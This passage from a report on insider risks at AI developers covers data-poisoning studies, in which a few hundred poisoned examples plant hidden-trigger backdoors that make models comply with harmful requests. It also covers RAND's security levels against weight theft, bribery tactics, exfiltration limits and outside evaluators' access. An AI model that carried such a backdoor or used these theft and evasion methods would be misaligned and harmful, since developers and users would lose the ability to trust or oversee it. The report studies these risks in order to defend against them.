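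Earlier experiments assumed that a poisoner controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would mean that large models were very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each designed to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

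The poisoning attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to reach 0.1 percent, the share used in one earlier experiment.

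Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on examples of how to answer requests. This is closer to the work of data vendors, whose contractors often write such examples. Poisoned examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests when a hidden phrase was present. Without the phrase the models behaved normally, so ordinary tests could have missed the problem. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

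In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that a poisoner's main obstacle has always been getting particular documents into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. A data vendor's worker has already overcome much of that difficulty, because the developer is paying for what the worker writes. Someone who writes 20 examples a day would finish 250 in two and a half weeks. However, the 250 figure comes from long documents in a model's initial training, so it may not apply to a vendor's examples. The vendor's reviewers might also notice something odd. Souly and colleagues mention that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that how practical this would be is less well studied.

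The results also don't show that anyone could sabotage a leading model in this way. A backdoor that produces gibberish does little harm, and earlier research found it harder to plant one that produces faulty code or bypasses safeguards. The largest model in the study would take up about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while leading models already reached terabytes in 2024. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training developers do before release. In another of their experiments, a phrase made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

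Developers have an advantage over poisoners because they can inspect the data and the finished model after the poisoner has chosen an approach. A developer that knows which worker supplied each example could also remove all of a suspected worker's contributions. But removing them from the data does not undo their effect on a model already trained on them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft of weights, not poisoning. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

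| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access only for people who need it, and a log of who used it |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; security reviews of vendors |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of weights; two-person approval; regular screening of people with access |
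| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or specially built hardware; supervised access for everyone |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2, but excludes them from the threats that level 2 should stop. A developer could therefore meet level 2 and still be exposed to a disloyal administrator. Nobody could achieve level 5 when RAND published the levels.

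Bribery is one of the 38 methods, and RAND thinks it is easier and less risky than many people assume. The buyer can hide that he works for a foreign state by posing as a company that pays engineers to try out a new product, or as a campaigner who shares the target's views. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, for instance, might agree to help slow it down. The buyer may also start by asking for a small favour, such as a copy of one file, and later threaten to expose the person who did it.

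In the economic model of betrayal, a contractor knows what he is selling. But if he thinks he is testing a harmless product for $1,000, he expects no penalty and feels no guilt, so the buyer can pay him very little. He hasn't betrayed the client yet, because he doesn't mean to act against it. Once the buyer threatens him, he risks harm by staying loyal, as anyone under coercion does. Higher pay would do little to prevent the initial mistake. Training people to recognise such approaches might help more, especially if they can report a mistake without losing their jobs.

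A US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, cited by RAND, found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. This figure would be more informative if we knew how many loyal employees had worried their colleagues in the same way. The same problem applies to figures on debt among spies.

RAND's examples of bribery and recruitment come from espionage, such as the cases of Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. None comes from an AI company. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk but disagreed widely about how feasible it was to recruit them. They disagreed more about the higher security levels than the lower. Some thought level 3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND offers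 the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a tested standard.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the same approach to training methods and other know-how. It identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes another five levels of protection. A developer can keep weights in a few guarded places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can give away a valuable method in a short conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. Data workers with no access to the weights may still know some of these methods, as the leaked instruction guides from Project Lily showed.

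### What developers promise about insiders

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made the same voluntary commitments in July 2023, in an agreement arranged by the White House. They said they would give access to unreleased weights only to people whose jobs required it and would set up programmes to detect insider threats. Their later policies are more detailed but harder to compare.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally promised to introduce stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights, if a model became capable of certain dangerous things. One set of safeguards was called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand "sophisticated insiders" or "state-compromised insiders". Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

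Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders therefore covered the people best placed to steal weights, including any contractor who administered those systems. Anthropic described the revision as minor. Later that month, it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect for Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

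It is unclear whether the exclusion still stands. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. The new structure does not restore the protection or confirm that Anthropic has given it up. The policy went from version 2.2 to version 3.4 in less than 14 months, so a promise about insiders is hard to rely on without checking its date.

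The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to recommend security at about level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. By RAND's definitions, only the models at levels 3 and 4 would have protection designed to stop insiders.

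OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security for more capable models, and its examples of security controls included restricting access and monitoring systems. Outsiders can learn from these examples which methods a developer might use, but they learn less about whether those methods would stop an administrator who had accepted a bribe.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about contractors. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to say which attackers their security is meant to stop and to include insiders among them.

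The code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control such access. It also calls for training staff to recognise and report insider threats, and for checking training data for signs of tampering. The data checks could help against a disloyal data worker, whom a rule about access to weights would not cover. Because betrayal is rare, most of the people flagged by the background checks will be loyal.

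### What each safeguard blocks

A thief who wants a model's weights has to reach them, copy them, move a very large file out and avoid being identified. Most safeguards obstruct one of those steps, and all of them cost money, take time or reduce goodwill.

The most basic limit is least access, where people can reach only what their work requires. It reduces the number of people a buyer could usefully approach. For level 3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 work with them freely on an isolated network, and 20 copy them. Such limits slow research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, but others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. In the few known leaks, the developer had already sent the weights to outsiders, which supports limiting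 access.

Expiring credentials stop people from keeping access they no longer need. RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access to the weights and that people renew their permission regularly. If a contractor's login lasts a week and nobody tells the client that he has left, the login will stay open for three or four days on average after he leaves, instead of indefinitely. The drawback is that people have to do paperwork more often.

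But expiry would not have stopped the system administrator who attacked a government agency the weekend after his dismissal, because he used an unauthorised account he had created earlier. On the day a person leaves, the client has to find and close every account that person can use, not just the one it issued.

Two-person approval prevents anyone from acting alone to copy weights or change the code that protects them. It works much better when few people have access. Suppose that any two people can approve a copy, that each person independently has a 2 percent chance of accepting a bribe, and that a buyer approaches all of them without being reported.

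| People with access | Chance of finding at least one seller | Chance of finding at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |

Requiring a second person's approval cuts the buyer's chance of success by more than four fifths when 20 people have access, but with 100 people he is still more likely than not to succeed. Choosing the approver at random would help further, because two sellers could no longer count on approving each other's requests. The rule fails if busy colleagues approve requests without reading them. For level 4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect. This gives more people a chance to block a malicious change, but it could also slow down an urgent repair.

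Evaluators who work on the developer's own machines can test a model without receiving a file they could sell. This blocks the theft of weights but not misuse of the model, as the Mythos incident showed. It also makes evaluators dependent on the developer they are checking. The developer may be able to see their test questions, and they have to trust that it has given them the right version of the model.

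Limits on outgoing data rely on the weights being large. RAND describes a server on which researchers can run any code but can each take out only a limited amount of data, such as one gigabyte a month. It suggests allowing perhaps 50 accounts. The next table shows how long it would take to steal a model whose weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. A thief might not need all of that data. A compressed copy that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 can still perform decently, and RAND warns that even a quarter of some models might be dangerous.

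| What the thief takes | Size | One researcher | 50 researchers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1,000 GB | 83 years | 20 months |
| A compressed copy | 250 GB | 21 years | 5 months |
| A quarter of the compressed copy | 62.5 GB | 5 years | 5 or 6 weeks |

A single contractor on a one-year contract would leave with very little. The individual limit is much weaker against a group, or against one intruder who controls many accounts. Fifty researchers who used their full allowances would take out 600 gigabytes. RAND also suggests keeping the total that leaves the server each year below 1 percent of the size of the weights, or 10 gigabytes in this example. A developer would therefore need to enforce the overall limit as well as the individual ones.

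RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. The limits would not protect a training method that a person can remember.

Limits on access may not stop an administrator who controls the server. Confidential computing is meant to address this by keeping the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. In mid-2024, however, the technology was not ready for routine use with AI chips and did not yet protect them against physical attacks.

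A developer that must send weights to partners can hide a different mark in each copy. The marks can help show whose copy leaked, though they don't prevent theft. In the earlier example, raising the chance of detection from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the lowest acceptable price from $192,000 to $384,000. Mistral's chief executive said its leaked model carried such a mark, but he did not say how much it had helped to trace the leak. Marks are useless if a secret buyer never lets anyone see the copy, and partners who compare their copies may be able to find and remove the marks.

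RAND suggests placing a decoy copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to open, so that any attempt to read the copy sets off an alarm. A contractor who already knows where the real weights are has no reason to touch the decoy, and RAND acknowledges that many experts consider decoys ineffective.

Ending a contract carefully matters because the contractor then has the least future pay to protect and may be angriest. The client can close all his accounts when it tells him the contract is over, check what he copied in the previous month, pay him promptly and explain the decision. Closing the accounts removes his remaining access, and prompt pay and a decent explanation may reduce his wish for revenge. But he may take it as an insult if he loses access in the middle of a meeting, and the client loses any work he would have done during a notice period.

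Greenberg's pay-cut study suggests that explanations can reduce theft, and the Carnegie Mellon cases show the danger of leaving accounts open. But neither is a test of these steps on contractors who could reach something worth millions. Many clients also could not carry them out alone, because a data vendor decides when to dismiss its workers and what to tell them. The client's contract could require the vendor to report every departure on the same day.

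### How much access outside evaluators should have

Most of these safeguards keep people away from the model, including those whose job is to check the developer's claims about it. This conflict between security and outside scrutiny became more pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for external auditors, the Associated Press reported.

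In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators need deeper access because those who can only ask a model questions will miss problems that they could find by examining its inner workings, fine-tuning it or reading the developer's records of how it was built. For example, an evaluator who didn't know the hidden phrase for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted would see a model that behaved normally. If the evaluator could search the training data, they might find the poisoned examples.

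The objection to giving evaluators deep access is that each one is another contractor who could betray the developer. The relative increase in risk depends on how many people already have the same access. Suppose that 100 employees can reach a model's weights and that each has a one-in-1,000 chance of stealing them. Adding ten evaluators with the same access and the same chance of stealing would raise the chance of at least one theft from 9.5 to 10.4 percent. If only ten employees had access, adding ten evaluators would nearly double the chance, from 1 to 2 percent. The objection is therefore strongest at developers that have already restricted their own staff's access.

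The number of people with access also doesn't reflect some of the risks and benefits specific to evaluators. One evaluation firm may work for several competing developers, so a single dishonest employee could learn the secrets of all of them. But evaluators may also discover sabotage or poor security that the developer's own staff have missed or kept quiet about. Even strict security requires some trusted outsiders. At level 3, RAND recommends giving an elite external team employee credentials and access to the design and code so that it can attack the developer's systems.

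Evaluators can examine a model closely without being given its weights. RAND describes an interface through which trusted researchers can fine-tune a model by sending in data and receiving results while the weights stay on the server. Researchers who need direct access could work in a room with no network connection, which no electronic device may enter or leave. Casper and colleagues suggest combining technical and physical safeguards like these with legal ones. A confidentiality agreement could protect the developer's methods while allowing evaluators to publish their safety findings.

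A room without a network connection makes large experiments slow and may exclude evaluators who live far away. The developer would also run the interface, so it could restrict a test that was going badly for it. An evaluator could guard against this by agreeing on the tests in advance and reporting any that the developer refused. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) addresses access in advance, with sections on how to select external reviewers and on the timing and access they get.

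Vetting evaluators would reduce the security risk but could also reduce the number of independent checks. INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025) warns that foreign states target contractors as well as employees to steal AI and other advanced technology. It proposes that companies and universities outside the classified world follow rules similar to those for staff with security clearances. But it acknowledges that background checks and other protections may be too expensive for small organisations, and recommends government funding for them. Many evaluators are small non-profits or university teams, so without such funding, strict rules might leave the work to a few large firms that depend on AI companies for much of their income.

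That dependence can keep a contractor loyal, but it can also give an evaluator who hopes for another contract a reason not to publish a damaging finding, much as USIS had a reason to rush its background checks. A developer could lower this risk by paying into a common fund that chose and paid the evaluators. Evaluators would then have less to lose by criticising the developer, but also less to lose by selling its secrets, so the fund would need to stop hiring anyone who leaked them.
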